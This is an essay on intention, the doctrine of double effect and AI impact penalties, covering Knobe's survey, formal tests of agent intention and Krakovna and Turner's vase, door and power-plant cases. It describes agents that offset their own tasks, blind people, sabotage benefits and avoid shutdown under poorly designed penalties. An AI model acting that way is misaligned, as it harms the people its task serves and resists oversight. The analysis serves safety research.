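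Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described a party of potholers whose leader, a fat man, gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping the others as the water rises. They could blast him out with a stick of dynamite. Foot considered whether they could say that they didn't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. She thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this as ridiculous, but would struggle to say why. If anything "very close" to what we aim at counts as part of our aim, we need a way to decide how close it must be.

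Bennett applied the same reasoning to the terror bomber, whose plan requires only that the civilians seem dead until the war is over. If they came back to life afterwards, the plan would still have worked. On a strict reading, then, even the terror bomber doesn't intend any deaths. The doctrine therefore no longer rules out terror bombing, which was the case that made it attractive.

One reply is that the terror bomber can make people seem dead only by killing them, so he does intend the killing as a means. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) points out that this reasoning may also apply to self-defence, Aquinas's own example. Suppose the only defence against a murderous attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at him from close range. Followers of Aquinas would say that the defender intends to stop the attacker and merely foresees his death. But if the bomber kills in order to make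 people seem dead, the defender may equally be killing in order to stop the attacker.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the question of closeness by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves his purpose, and whether that involvement harms them. If both are true, Quinn called it *direct agency*. If the agent intends nothing for the victims, or what he intends for them isn't what harms them, the agency is *indirect*. The terror bomber needs the civilians under his bombs, so his agency is direct whether or not he strictly intends that they die. Quinn did not treat direct agency as always forbidden, but he thought it needed more good to justify it because it presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

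This handles the two companies well. The tyre burner's whole plan was to expose the farmer to smoke, so he can't defend himself by saying that he wanted the farmer to leave, not to damage his lungs. The power company's plan doesn't involve the people downwind and would work just as well if the valley were empty.

*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) describes a case that is a problem for Quinn's definition of direct agency. Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date without Sam there, so he gets Sam to go to a coffeehouse by making up a story about the music. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes, violated a minor right of Sam's by deceiving him, and harm followed. Under Quinn's wording, Jack's deception counts as direct agency in Sam's death, which seems absurd.

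One could tighten the wording to require that the harm come from exactly the aspect of events that served the purpose. In Jack's case, that aspect was Sam's absence from the library, and the road to the coffeehouse was incidental. But then the terror bomber can say that the appearance of deaths served his purpose and the real deaths were incidental. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn's account has the closeness problem after all.

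A requirement of foresight would at least handle the case of Jack, who had no idea that Sam would die. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless include one in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, a more recent secular defence based on Quinn's distinction. Their version also applies only where some harm is necessary for the good and the agent has chosen the least serious harm that will achieve it, so an operator who could have bought a filter cannot invoke it.

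The closeness problem has no agreed solution, but it matters little for ordinary pollution. It arises when a harm is very closely connected to the agent's means, as with the fat man and the dynamite. Illness downwind isn't a means of producing electricity under any plausible description. For the power company, the hard questions are whether the benefit is large enough and whether the company has done enough to reduce the harm.

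### Does intention settle what is permissible?

Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She thought it would be very odd to reply that it depends on what he would be intending when he dropped the bombs. In her view, he needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the likely number of deaths, and examining his own intentions would not help him determine whether he may go ahead.

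T. M. Scanlon reached a similar conclusion by separating two kinds of moral assessment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a bad intention doesn't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, but it can explain what was wrong with the way the person decided. If two power company directors run identical plants with identical filters, and one secretly enjoys the thought of neighbours coughing, he is a worse man than the other, but it is permissible for both to keep their plants open.

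Defenders of the doctrine answer that Thomson and Scanlon then need another explanation of why terror bombing is wrong in cases where strategic bombing that kills as many people is not. One possible explanation is that war creates a special permission to attack military targets, which does not cover a raid on a city that has none, whatever the pilot intends. Philosophers still disagree about whether this explains the difference or merely restates it.

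One case in Foot's essay is closer to a power plant than either bomber is. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who can't be moved. His death is plainly a side effect that is of no use to anybody, and five lives outweigh one. Yet Foot thought that the hospital should not make the gas, and expected that the dead man's relatives would win if they sued. She argued that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them. If she was right, someone can meet the standard conditions for causing an unintended harm and still do wrong.

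Intention still helps predict behaviour. If a civilian crawls out of the rubble, the terror bomber has a reason to drop another bomb and the strategic bomber doesn't. If an inspector fits a filter at public expense, the tyre burner will look for a way to remove it. Even if Thomson and Scanlon are right about permissibility, people have good reason to care whether an artificial agent intends a harm, because an agent that does will work around whatever prevents it.

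### The chairman and the environment

All of this assumes that people can tell what somebody intended before they decide whether he did wrong. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested this assumption on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each read one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and the environment suffers. The second story is the same except that the programme *helps* the environment, which the chairman doesn't care about either.

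The chairman's attitude, knowledge and reason for acting were the same in both stories. Yet 82% of the people who read about the harm said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally.

To check that the result didn't depend on people's views about corporations, Knobe ran a second experiment in which 42 people judged a story about a lieutenant who sends his squad up a hill. The order moves the men into the line of fire in one version and out of it in the other. In both, the lieutenant cares only about the hill. The harm was called intentional by 77% of people, and the rescue by 30%. Across both experiments, average ratings were 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the effect intentional.

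The samples were small, but Many Labs 2, a project in which dozens of laboratories reran well-known psychology experiments, found the same asymmetry among several thousand people. The philosopher Alfred Mele had argued that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional, but he withdrew the claim after reading an early version of the original paper.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *The Knobe Effect*, a review by Adam Feltz, divides the explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman offer one of the second kind. They suggest that people say "intentionally" to blame the chairman, because denying it would sound like letting him off. Knobe notes in reply that they don't dispute the survey results, only what such results reveal. Edouard Machery, in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008), proposes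 that people see the harm as a cost the chairman knowingly incurs to make a profit, and that they think of costs as incurred intentionally. Someone who pays an extra dollar for a large drink pays it intentionally, even though he would rather keep the dollar. But if the drink happens to come in a souvenir cup, he doesn't seem to have acquired the cup intentionally.

Whichever explanation is right, the result is a problem for sorting an agent's effects by asking people which ones were intended. People would probably call the plant's smoke intentional and the falcons on its chimney accidental, though the agent aimed at neither. Their answers would partly reflect how bad they think each effect is. The doctrine of double effect has the same problem. It uses intention to help decide whether an act was wrong, which is circular if the judgement of intention already depends on a judgement of wrongness.

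Language models can acquire the same bias. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families 80 scenarios like the chairman's, half harmful and half helpful, and asked them to rate intention from 0 to 10. Models trained only to predict text rated harms and benefits much alike. After further training to follow instructions and suit human preferences, all rated harms as more intentional. The difference disappeared when the researchers replaced the activity in one critical layer of a fine-tuned model with that of its untuned version. A language model used to judge what another agent intended may therefore reproduce the human bias.

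### A test for artificial agents

A formal definition could avoid the circle by ignoring how good or bad an effect is for anyone but the agent, though not everyone expects this to succeed. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on intention in artificial agents, cites a standard textbook on multiagent systems that called the attempt the road to hell.

The most developed attempts share one idea. To find out whether an agent acted in order to bring about some outcome, suppose that the outcome will happen anyway. If the agent then has no reason left to prefer its action, the outcome was its reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gave this a mathematical form in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined it. Let a be the action the agent chose, a′ an alternative,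 U the agent's utility (a number for how well things go by its own lights) and O a set of outcomes. The agent intends O if, for some alternative a′,

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with O fixed as it would be under a]

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. E stands for the expected value, the average over whatever the agent is unsure of. The requirement about smaller sets keeps out passengers. Fixing the electricity and the smoke together would also remove the agent's reason to build, but fixing the electricity alone is enough, so the smoke drops out. Some outcomes count only as part of a larger set. If Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits, then no single one explains the gift, but she intends all three.

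We can apply the test to the hypothetical plant. The agent gets 10 if electricity reaches the houses and loses 1 if it buys a filter. For simplicity, we assume that the plant can't be built without a temporary road, but that laying the road doesn't change the agent's utility. Its utility has no term for smoke, so it builds the plant without a filter and scores 10.

| Outcome guaranteed in advance | Best alternative | Its score | Intended? |
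|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in the houses | Build nothing | 10 | Yes |
| Temporary road | Build the plant without laying a road | 10 | Yes |
| Smoke over the valley | Build the plant with a filter | 9 | No |
| Falcons on the chimney | Build the plant with a filter | 9 | No |

The test separates ends and means from by-products, as its inventors wanted. It puts the falcons in the same category as the smoke because the classification doesn't depend on whether anyone approves of an effect. But an agent deciding what to clean up needs a different distinction. A sensible builder leaves the electricity and the falcons alone and removes the road and the smoke, so each half of the table contains one effect to keep and one to remove.

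A second difficulty comes from Ward and colleagues' proof that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. Smoke that doesn't affect the agent's utility can't be intended, however much of it there is. Like the chairman, the agent doesn't care about the harm at all. By leaving smoke out of the agent's utility, the designer both causes the pollution and guarantees that the agent doesn't intend it.

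Suppose instead that the designer subtracts 0.5 from the agent's score for each of the three units of smoke. The plant now scores 8.5 without a filter and 9 with one, so the agent adds the filter. If clean air were guaranteed, it would leave the filter off and score 10. By the same test, this agent *intends* the clean air. The people downwind need the agent to have this intention, because the mere absence of a bad one did not help them.

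The closeness problem also arises in formal models, as a choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the person intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest using a single variable when the person can't even imagine one without the other. Similarly, a modeller who treats "the furnace burns and smokes" as one event will conclude that the plant's operator intends the smoke.

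Many logics of intention imply that an agent who intends one thing also intends anything equivalent to it, so they count unwanted side effects as intended. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that this inference fails even when the equivalence is logical. It proposes making intentions sensitive to the subject matter of a decision, so that an agent can intend only one of two propositions that are true in exactly the same circumstances.

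The law sometimes counts more harms as intended than any of these definitions do. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money doesn't want the passengers to die, but lawyers can treat the deaths as *indirectly* intended because they were practically certain. Ward and colleagues say their definition covers only direct intent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car, and the car's destruction doesn't count as intended. Under a rule of indirect intent it would, and so would smoke that an operator knows is certain to follow.

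### The designer's intention and the agent's

A company and its agent can intend different things. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the end of a level to collect a coin. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of a trained agent, it still ran to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change its behaviour, so getting the coin can't have been its only reason for running. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places did change course when the coin moved, which suggests that it was trying to get the coin.

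Such experiments don't require looking inside the agent, but they can mislead. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. It is more likely that the added sentence alerted the model to what the text was about, or changed how it balanced being helpful with being harmless, than that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, as a naive reading of the test would suggest.

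*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition by Ward and colleagues to the design instead. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This matters when the agent knows less than its owner. A company that burns tyres to drive the farmer away might use an agent that is rewarded for each tyre burned and has no information about him. The company intends to drive him away, but the agent doesn't. A power company that knows about the smoke and leaves it out of its agent's reward doesn't intend to drive him away, but it still foresees the harm. The company has the duty to prevent it, whether or not its agent can represent smoke.

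The mismatch can also involve good effects. Suppose the company rewards its agent according to a meter at the plant's gate. If the meter reading were guaranteed, the agent would build nothing, so it intends the reading. If electricity in the houses were guaranteed, the agent would still build the plant, because it would still need the meter to turn. By the formal test, powering the houses is therefore a by-product for the agent, even though it is the company's purpose. An agent instructed to undo whatever it didn't intend would have a reason to cut off the houses, as long as the meter kept turning.

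## How a penalty can make an agent undo its own task

An agent whose goal is a certain meter reading would cut off power to the houses only if someone told it to undo every effect it hadn't intended. An impact penalty can give an agent a reason to cut them off without that instruction. Suppose the power company rewards its agent once, when the turbines first run, and subtracts a penalty for every difference from the world in which the agent did nothing. The houses are dark in that world, so once the agent has collected its reward, keeping them lit only adds to its penalty. It can stop this by turning the plant off again.

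Researchers call it *offsetting* when an agent undoes or counteracts the effects of its own earlier actions. Offsetting is sometimes appropriate, as when a builder digs up a temporary road, but it is a problem when the agent reverses what the task was for. In slides on side effects, Krakovna (2019) wrote that a good measure of side effects should give the agent no incentive to undo the effects of achieving its objective. Her example was an agent that rescues a vase from a dog and then undoes the rescue. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that builds a car and immediately takes it apart.

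### The vase on the conveyor belt

The standard test, by Krakovna and colleagues, puts a vase on the same kind of belt that carried the sushi. If nobody touches the vase, it falls off the end of the belt and breaks. The agent's task is to take the vase off the belt, and it gets its reward as soon as it does. After that, it should leave the vase alone.

A penalty with the initial inaction baseline compares the actual world with one where the agent never moved. The vase is in pieces in that world but whole in the actual one, so the agent is penalized for the difference at every step until the episode ends. If the agent puts the vase back, the belt carries it to the edge, it breaks, and the two worlds match again.

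Some invented numbers show how strong this incentive is. The agent earns 50 points for lifting the vase off, and 17 steps remain. A whole vase deviates from the baseline by 0.2 and β is 10, so the agent loses 2 points for each step the vase is whole. Suppose that if the agent puts the vase straight back, it loses these points for three steps before the vase breaks.

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Score |
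|---|---|---|---|
| Never touch the vase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue the vase and leave it alone | 50 | 17 × 2 = 34 | 16 |
| Rescue the vase and put it back | 50 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 44 |

The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects 50 points and destroys it.

Changing the penalty weight β doesn't help. Leaving the rescued vase off the belt scores 50 − 3.4β and putting it back scores 50 − 0.6β, so putting it back is better whenever β is above zero. If β is above about 83, even putting it back scores below zero, so the agent never touches the vase and it breaks on the belt. The power plant with a filter had a range of workable weights until the impact of the electricity grew too large, but the rescued vase has no such range, however small the deviation.

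This assumes that putting the vase back is free. If it took effort worth c points, the agent would do it only when

β · d · n > c

where d is the deviation at each step and n is the number of steps of penalty that the agent avoids. Here the left side is 10 × 0.2 × 14 = 28, so an agent that had to spend 30 points on putting the vase back would leave it where it was. Demolishing a power plant takes a great deal of effort, but switching it off takes very little. And n is large for anything built to last, which means that the longer a benefit would continue, the stronger the agent's reason to end it.

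### What the agents did

Krakovna and colleagues tested this with agents that learned by tabular Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table estimating the future reward of every action in every state. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The agents earned 50 points for lifting the vase off the belt and lost none for moving. They practised for 9,000 episodes while the share of random moves fell gradually to zero, then played 1,000 more without any. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds and, as in the sushi test, kept the best of eight values of β for each penalty.

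An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, because it had nothing to gain by putting the vase back on the belt. Under the initial inaction baseline, agents with either discounted relative reachability or the discounted can-I-get-back measure scored 0. They took the vase off the belt and then put it back on, so a penalty intended to protect things like vases led them to break one they would otherwise have left whole.

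So poor tuning doesn't explain these zeros either. A ninth weight would probably have done no better because, as in the example with invented numbers, even a very small penalty is enough to make the agent undo its task when undoing it loses no reward.

Every penalty with the starting-state baseline did well in the vase world, since the vase was whole at the start. The same baseline made agents take the sushi. The two worlds have nearly the same layout, with a belt that carries an object to its end, where it is lost unless the agent intervenes. But the diner wants to eat the sushi, while the designer wants to save the vase, and neither baseline reflects these preferences. Every penalty with the stepwise inaction baseline did well in both worlds.

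### Why some measures escaped

Under the initial inaction baseline, the result also depended on the deviation measure:

| Deviation measure | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent get back to the baseline? | Put the vase back | Left it alone |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Put the vase back | Left it alone |
| Relative reachability, gains and losses | Put the vase back | Put the vase back |
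| Attainable utility, losses only | Mixed | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, gains and losses | Put the vase back | Not tested |

Krakovna and colleagues say the mixed result probably occurred because learning had not converged. The other results follow from what each measure counts as a loss.

On AXRP, Krakovna explained that a measure of lost options counts a rescued vase as a loss because breaking it would take time. In the comparison world the vase is already broken, so states with a broken vase are immediately available. An agent with a whole vase would need a few steps to reach them. If it needs three steps and γ is 0.99, a broken vase counts as 0.99³, or about 0.97, of an option, and the agent has "lost" 0.03. That is much less than the 0.2 in the invented example, but the agent earns nothing for keeping the vase whole, so it has no reason to accept even this small loss.

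An undiscounted measure depends only on whether the agent could ever reach a state, regardless of how long it takes. After rescuing a vase, the agent can still break it, so no states have become unreachable. The penalty for the rescue is therefore zero, and the agent has nothing to offset. If the measure also counts gains, the penalty returns, because the agent can reach states with a whole vase that it could not reach if the vase had broken.

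The escape also works for objects other than vases. Under an undiscounted measure that counts only losses, an agent can never lower its penalty by reversing a change it has made, because any option it could recover that way was never lost. For the same reason, the measure doesn't penalize reversible changes. An agent can take a machine apart and leave the parts on the floor without penalty, as long as it could put the machine back together. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes needs the stepwise baseline.

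Turner and colleagues found the same behaviour in their own version of the test. Most of their agents chose moves by planning nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Rescuing the vase earned 1 point, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if the vase went back on the belt. Agents with attainable utility and the initial inaction baseline put it back, as did agents with discounted relative reachability. Agents with attainable utility and the stepwise baseline left it off the belt. The two kinds of attainable utility agent differed only in the baseline, and both planned with a perfect model, so clumsy trial and error is unlikely to explain the difference.

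### When the benefit reaches other people

Most tasks, unlike rescuing a vase, are worth doing because of how people respond to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described several such cases in *Low impact*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital. In one, someone tells an agent to paint all cars pink with as little other impact as possible. The owners then notice that their cars are pink and talk about it. This wouldn't have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty counts it. The agent can reduce the penalty by obscuring people's vision so that they never notice.

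The initial inaction baseline protected the man eating sushi because he would have eaten it with or without the agent. It doesn't protect the car owners, because they are reacting to something the agent did. An agent with this baseline leaves people alone in matters unrelated to its work, but has a reason to interfere with them once its work affects them.

The undiscounted, losses-only measure wouldn't help here either. The agent could repaint a car, but once the owner has seen it in pink, the agent can't reach a state in which he never saw it. Such a state is still reachable in the comparison world, so the measure counts his seeing it as a permanent loss. The agent can't reverse that loss, but it can prevent it by keeping the owner from looking.

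In the second case, the agent's task is to cure cancer. If it succeeds, fewer people die each year, the world's population rises and hospitals lose income. An agent that tries to keep the global death rate at the level of the comparison world could kill as many people as the cure saves.

Whether this plan lowers the agent's penalty depends on how much detail the measure records about the world. Lindner and colleagues report that Armstrong and Levinstein advised against overly detailed descriptions, which can lead an agent to base its decisions on irrelevant facts. But if the measure records only the total number of deaths, the agent can offset the deaths it prevented with the deaths of other people. A measure that records each person would count those other deaths as extra differences. The agent would then come closest to the comparison world if the cured patients themselves died when the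 cancer would have killed them.

In Yudkowsky's third case, an agent helps protect humanity from a hostile AI. The agent's success makes a catastrophe less likely, which is an enormous change by almost any measure. The agent could cancel this change by making a catastrophe more likely again, for instance by building devices that might randomly produce a hostile AI.

These are thought experiments, and they assume an agent that can predict and manipulate whole populations. But the incentive is the same as in the vase example. The agent has already earned its reward, the benefit adds to its penalty, and it can cancel the benefit. Yudkowsky also warns that early tests may not reveal such behaviour. A weak agent might never think of affecting what people notice, so it would seem to behave well, but a more capable successor with the same incentives might think of it.

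One possible fix is to exempt from the penalty everything that follows from completing the task. Then the agent could let people notice that their cars are pink and let death rates fall. But suppose it paints the cars with microscopic self-copying machines, which keep copying themselves after the last car is pink and eventually consume some bystanders. The exemption would cover this too, because it also follows from completing the task. The exemption would need to include the car owners' surprise but exclude the spread of the machines, even though painting the cars causes both.

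### Making each change the new normal

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid penalizing the agent repeatedly for one action. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, it is penalized for the difference between that outcome and one where the vase stays on the belt and breaks. At the next step, the vase is already safe and would stay safe if the agent did nothing, so doing nothing carries no penalty.

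With the earlier numbers and a deviation of 0.2 for the rescue, the agent loses 2 points once and finishes with 48. Putting the vase back would be a second change with its own penalty. Even if that penalty were also only 2 points, the agent would finish with 46, so it leaves the vase alone. Under a measure of lost options, the second penalty would probably be larger, because breaking a vase destroys options that no later action can restore.

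For this to work, the penalty has to account for later effects. When the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the vase is still whole, so comparing the two worlds at that instant would leave out the damage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared forecasts of what would happen in each world if the agent did nothing more.

The same reasoning applies to the pink cars. When the agent paints a car, it incurs a penalty once for the paint and the reactions it forecasts. After that, the default is that the owner walks outside and sees a pink car. Covering the owner's eyes would depart from that default, so the agent would incur another penalty.

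The incentive to undo the finished task is gone, but the agent still has a reason to do the task badly from the start. Suppose it gets a reward of 50 for producing a drug that clears tumours and can choose between two drugs. With the first, patients live decades longer, and the outcome deviates by 3 units from the forecast without the drug. With the second, the tumours disappear but the patients die of other causes at about the time the cancer would have killed them, and the deviation is 0.5. With β at 10, the first drug scores 20 and the second 45, so the agent chooses the second, which leaves no benefit to undo. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry about the agent that protects humanity, which might carry out its plan in the way least likely to work.

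The stepwise baseline may also be easy to evade. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that creating a second agent lets an agent defeat any impact measure that uses this baseline. The baseline also discourages every kind of undoing, so it removes the agent's reason to reverse changes that it should reverse.

### How much of the fault lay in the reward

Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that she had become less excited about her test because its reward was poorly designed. The agent earned points for taking the vase off the belt but none for keeping it intact, so it lost nothing by breaking the vase afterwards.

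The reward had already caused a problem in the first version of the test, where the agent repeatedly put the vase on the belt and took it off again, presumably to collect the reward each time. Krakovna stopped this by arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. She called the fix a hack and said that in a more realistic world the agent could probably keep repeating this. A reward that encourages an agent to endanger a vase in order to rescue it again is faulty with or without an impact penalty.

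She suggested that the task reward should specify what the agent should achieve and the impact penalty should specify what it should avoid. Keeping the vase whole is then part of the task, so the reward should prevent its destruction. In the invented example, a reward of 3 points for every step with a whole vase would outweigh the penalty of 2, so the agent would leave the vase alone. Krakovna and colleagues likewise recommend in their 2020 paper rewarding the completed state instead of the act.

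The criticism is fair, but the penalty also contributed to the problem. With the same reward and no penalty, the agent left the vase whole in nearly every run. The reward made the agent indifferent to what happened to the vase afterwards, and the penalty then gave it a reason to break the vase. A designer who adds this kind of penalty therefore has to specify the task reward more completely than they would without it. Krakovna acknowledged this extra work as a disadvantage.

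For a vase, the extra work is small because the only benefit is that the vase stays unbroken. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked about a cure for cancer, which lets people live longer and do things with their extra years, and about the invention of the internet. An agent might technically produce such a thing but prevent anyone from using it, and it seems very hard to write a reward that covers every good consequence of a general-purpose tool. Krakovna agreed that specifying all these consequences is difficult and that they can be hard to separate from side effects. She wasn't sure that specifying them all was feasible, and thought it might require information about human preferences.

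Lindner and colleagues think the general cause of the problem is that designers leave benefits out of the reward. A task's consequences are often the reason somebody wanted it done, but except in simple cases, a designer can't assign a reward to each of them, so most get zero by omission. These zeros do no harm until a penalty applies to every difference from the world without the agent, which gives each forgotten benefit a negative value. The company that asked for a power plant probably never thought to mention the clinic's vaccines, so its agent is penalized if the refrigerator that stores them keeps working.

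## How an agent loses its reason to clean up

Suppose an agent has built most of a nuclear power plant. The plant will soon start running no matter what the agent does, but its safety features are unfinished, and without them it will release dangerous radiation. The agent can finish them or do nothing. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher, suggested this case to Filan as a test for impact penalties.

The agent should finish the safety features. But the stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which here leads to radiation. The agent therefore receives no penalty for letting the radiation escape, and departs from the baseline if it prevents it. Under this baseline, each change the agent makes becomes part of the default, which is why a nuclear accident is now the default and why the agent had no reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

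Filan used the case to check whether a penalty depends too much on the order of the work. An agent that builds the safety features before the reactor never reaches a point where doing nothing would release radiation. Both orders could lead to the same plant, but an agent that starts with the reactor may never add the safety features.

### Harm that arrives late

Delayed effects also cause a simpler problem for this baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is still whole, so there is no damage to count. From then on, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing more, so the broken vase matches the baseline and the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it.

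The usual remedy is to compare forecasts of what follows from each state if the agent does nothing more. Such a forecast is called an *inaction rollout*. If F(s) stands for the outcome of the forecast from s, the penalty for a step becomes

β · d(F(s), F(s′))

When the agent lets go of the vase, the forecast from the actual state ends with the vase broken on the pavement, while the forecast from the baseline state ends with the agent still holding it intact. The agent therefore receives the penalty when it lets go, before the vase breaks.

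### The open door

With rollouts, the agent pays for a delayed harm when it sets the harm in motion. It may still have no reason to stop the harm afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent whose task is to go to the store:

1. The agent is in the house, with the door shut and a vase intact. If it does nothing, the vase stays intact.
2. It opens the door and goes outside. The vase is still intact, but if the door stays open, the wind will knock it over.
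3. It either walks on to the store and the vase breaks, or closes the door first and the vase survives.

When the agent opens the door, the forecast includes a broken vase, so the agent receives the penalty for one. This happens even if the agent is about to close the door, because the forecast assumes it does nothing more. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default, so walking away adds no further penalty.

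Invented numbers can illustrate the agent's choice. The agent earns 20 points for reaching the store, receives a 5-point penalty if the vase is broken, and loses 1 point for the effort of closing the door. For simplicity, only the vase counts as impact, and under the initial inaction baseline the agent receives the penalty once, at the end.

| Plan | Stepwise, counting only losses | Stepwise, counting any change | Initial inaction |
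|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go out and leave the door open | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| Go out and close the door | 20 − 5 − 1 = 14 | 20 − 5 − 5 − 1 = 9 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

Only the agent with the initial inaction baseline closes the door. A heavier penalty doesn't make the others close it. If the penalty for a broken vase is 25 points, both stepwise agents stay at home, although they could go out, close the door and harm nothing.

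The experiments by Krakovna and colleagues did not include the door, but the argument about it follows from how the penalties are defined.

### Having no reason to clean up, and having a reason not to

The two stepwise columns show different failures, which are easy to confuse because the door stays open in both. Let c be the cost of cleaning up and d the deviation that the harm would cause. Cleaning up changes the agent's score by

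- −c under the stepwise baseline, if the penalty counts only losses;
- −c − βd under the stepwise baseline, if the penalty counts any change;
- βd − c under the initial inaction baseline.

An agent whose penalty counts only losses has no reason to clean up. Saving the vase doesn't change its penalty, so even a tiny effort is enough to deter it. A penalty that counts any change discourages the agent from cleaning up, and does so more strongly as the harm gets worse.

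The difference matters when correcting the agent's behaviour. Suppose finishing the nuclear plant's safety features loses the agent 2 points, and the radiation would carry a penalty of 100. If the penalty counts only losses, a bonus of 3 points for a safe plant is enough to make the agent finish them. If it counts any change, the bonus has to exceed 102. A designer worried about radiation might also raise the penalty weight β, but if the penalty counts any change, this would give the agent even more reason to leave the safety features unfinished.

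Attainable utility counts any change, so it can penalize cleaning up. Relative reachability counts only losses, but its discounted version also slightly penalizes cleaning up, for the same reason that it penalized rescuing the vase on the belt.

### Braking at a red light

In her post as Vika, Krakovna gives an example in which the agent has to undo its own action partway through the task. The agent earns a reward for driving along a straight road from A to B. It accelerates, and the car then keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent does something. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light.

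With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates. When it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is already the default outcome, so driving on adds no penalty. Krakovna notes that the agent would probably be penalized for stopping. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent has a reason to brake because the comparison is with a world where the car stays parked and the pedestrian is unharmed.

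Braking is a form of offsetting, because it undoes the acceleration. After the pedestrian has crossed, the agent accelerates again, repeating a step that the task needs. To brake at all, the agent must be able to undo its own actions, and it must do so during the task because cleaning up at the end would be too late.

In the comments on Krakovna's post, Armstrong objected that some changes matter, such as the car killing a pedestrian, while others don't, such as the car making a pigeon fly off the road. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, and that the deviation measure should give more weight to the pedestrian's death than to the pigeon's flight, since the death removes more options.

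Another commenter suggested comparing both choices with the present moment, when the pedestrian is alive. Killing the pedestrian would then count as a bigger change than braking. Turner liked the idea but said it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is running at present, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large change.

### Why the inaction baselines fail in opposite cases

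Krakovna describes the problem as a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding an incentive to offset. The stepwise baseline removes the agent's reason to undo its finished task, but also its reason to stop a harm that its earlier actions started. The initial inaction baseline keeps both reasons. The starting-state baseline avoids this tradeoff but leads to interference.

Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to how it would have been without the agent. The only difference is that the vase's survival was the purpose of the rescue, while the agent opened the door just to get to the store. Lindner and colleagues generalise from this that offsetting is desirable when it undoes states that are only instrumental to the task, and undesirable when it undoes the task's consequences. The same reasoning should cover by-products such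 as radiation, which are not steps towards the goal.

Neither baseline contains this information. Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that existing baselines either remove every incentive to offset or allow both kinds of offsetting, and that the problem needed a new baseline. Krakovna prefers to keep the initial inaction baseline and design the task reward to protect the task's effects.

### Precautions before and repairs after

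The stepwise baseline does give the agent a reason to take precautions, as long as it takes them early enough. Suppose the agent can fit a spring to the door before it goes out, which would lose it 2 points. The forecast after it opens the door is then that the door will swing shut by itself and the vase will stay intact, so the agent gets no penalty for a broken vase. It fits the spring because it scores 18 that way instead of 15. Similarly, an agent that foresees the radiation has a reason to build the safety features first.

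The failure is therefore most serious when the agent discovers a harm late. Suppose the power plant's warm water kills fish, and the agent didn't foresee this when it built the outlet. Its forecast at the time contained no dead fish, so it received no penalty for them. When it notices the fish dying, their deaths are already part of the default outcome, so the penalty gives it no reason to move the outlet. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent would receive a penalty from the time it discovered the harm until it fixed the outlet.

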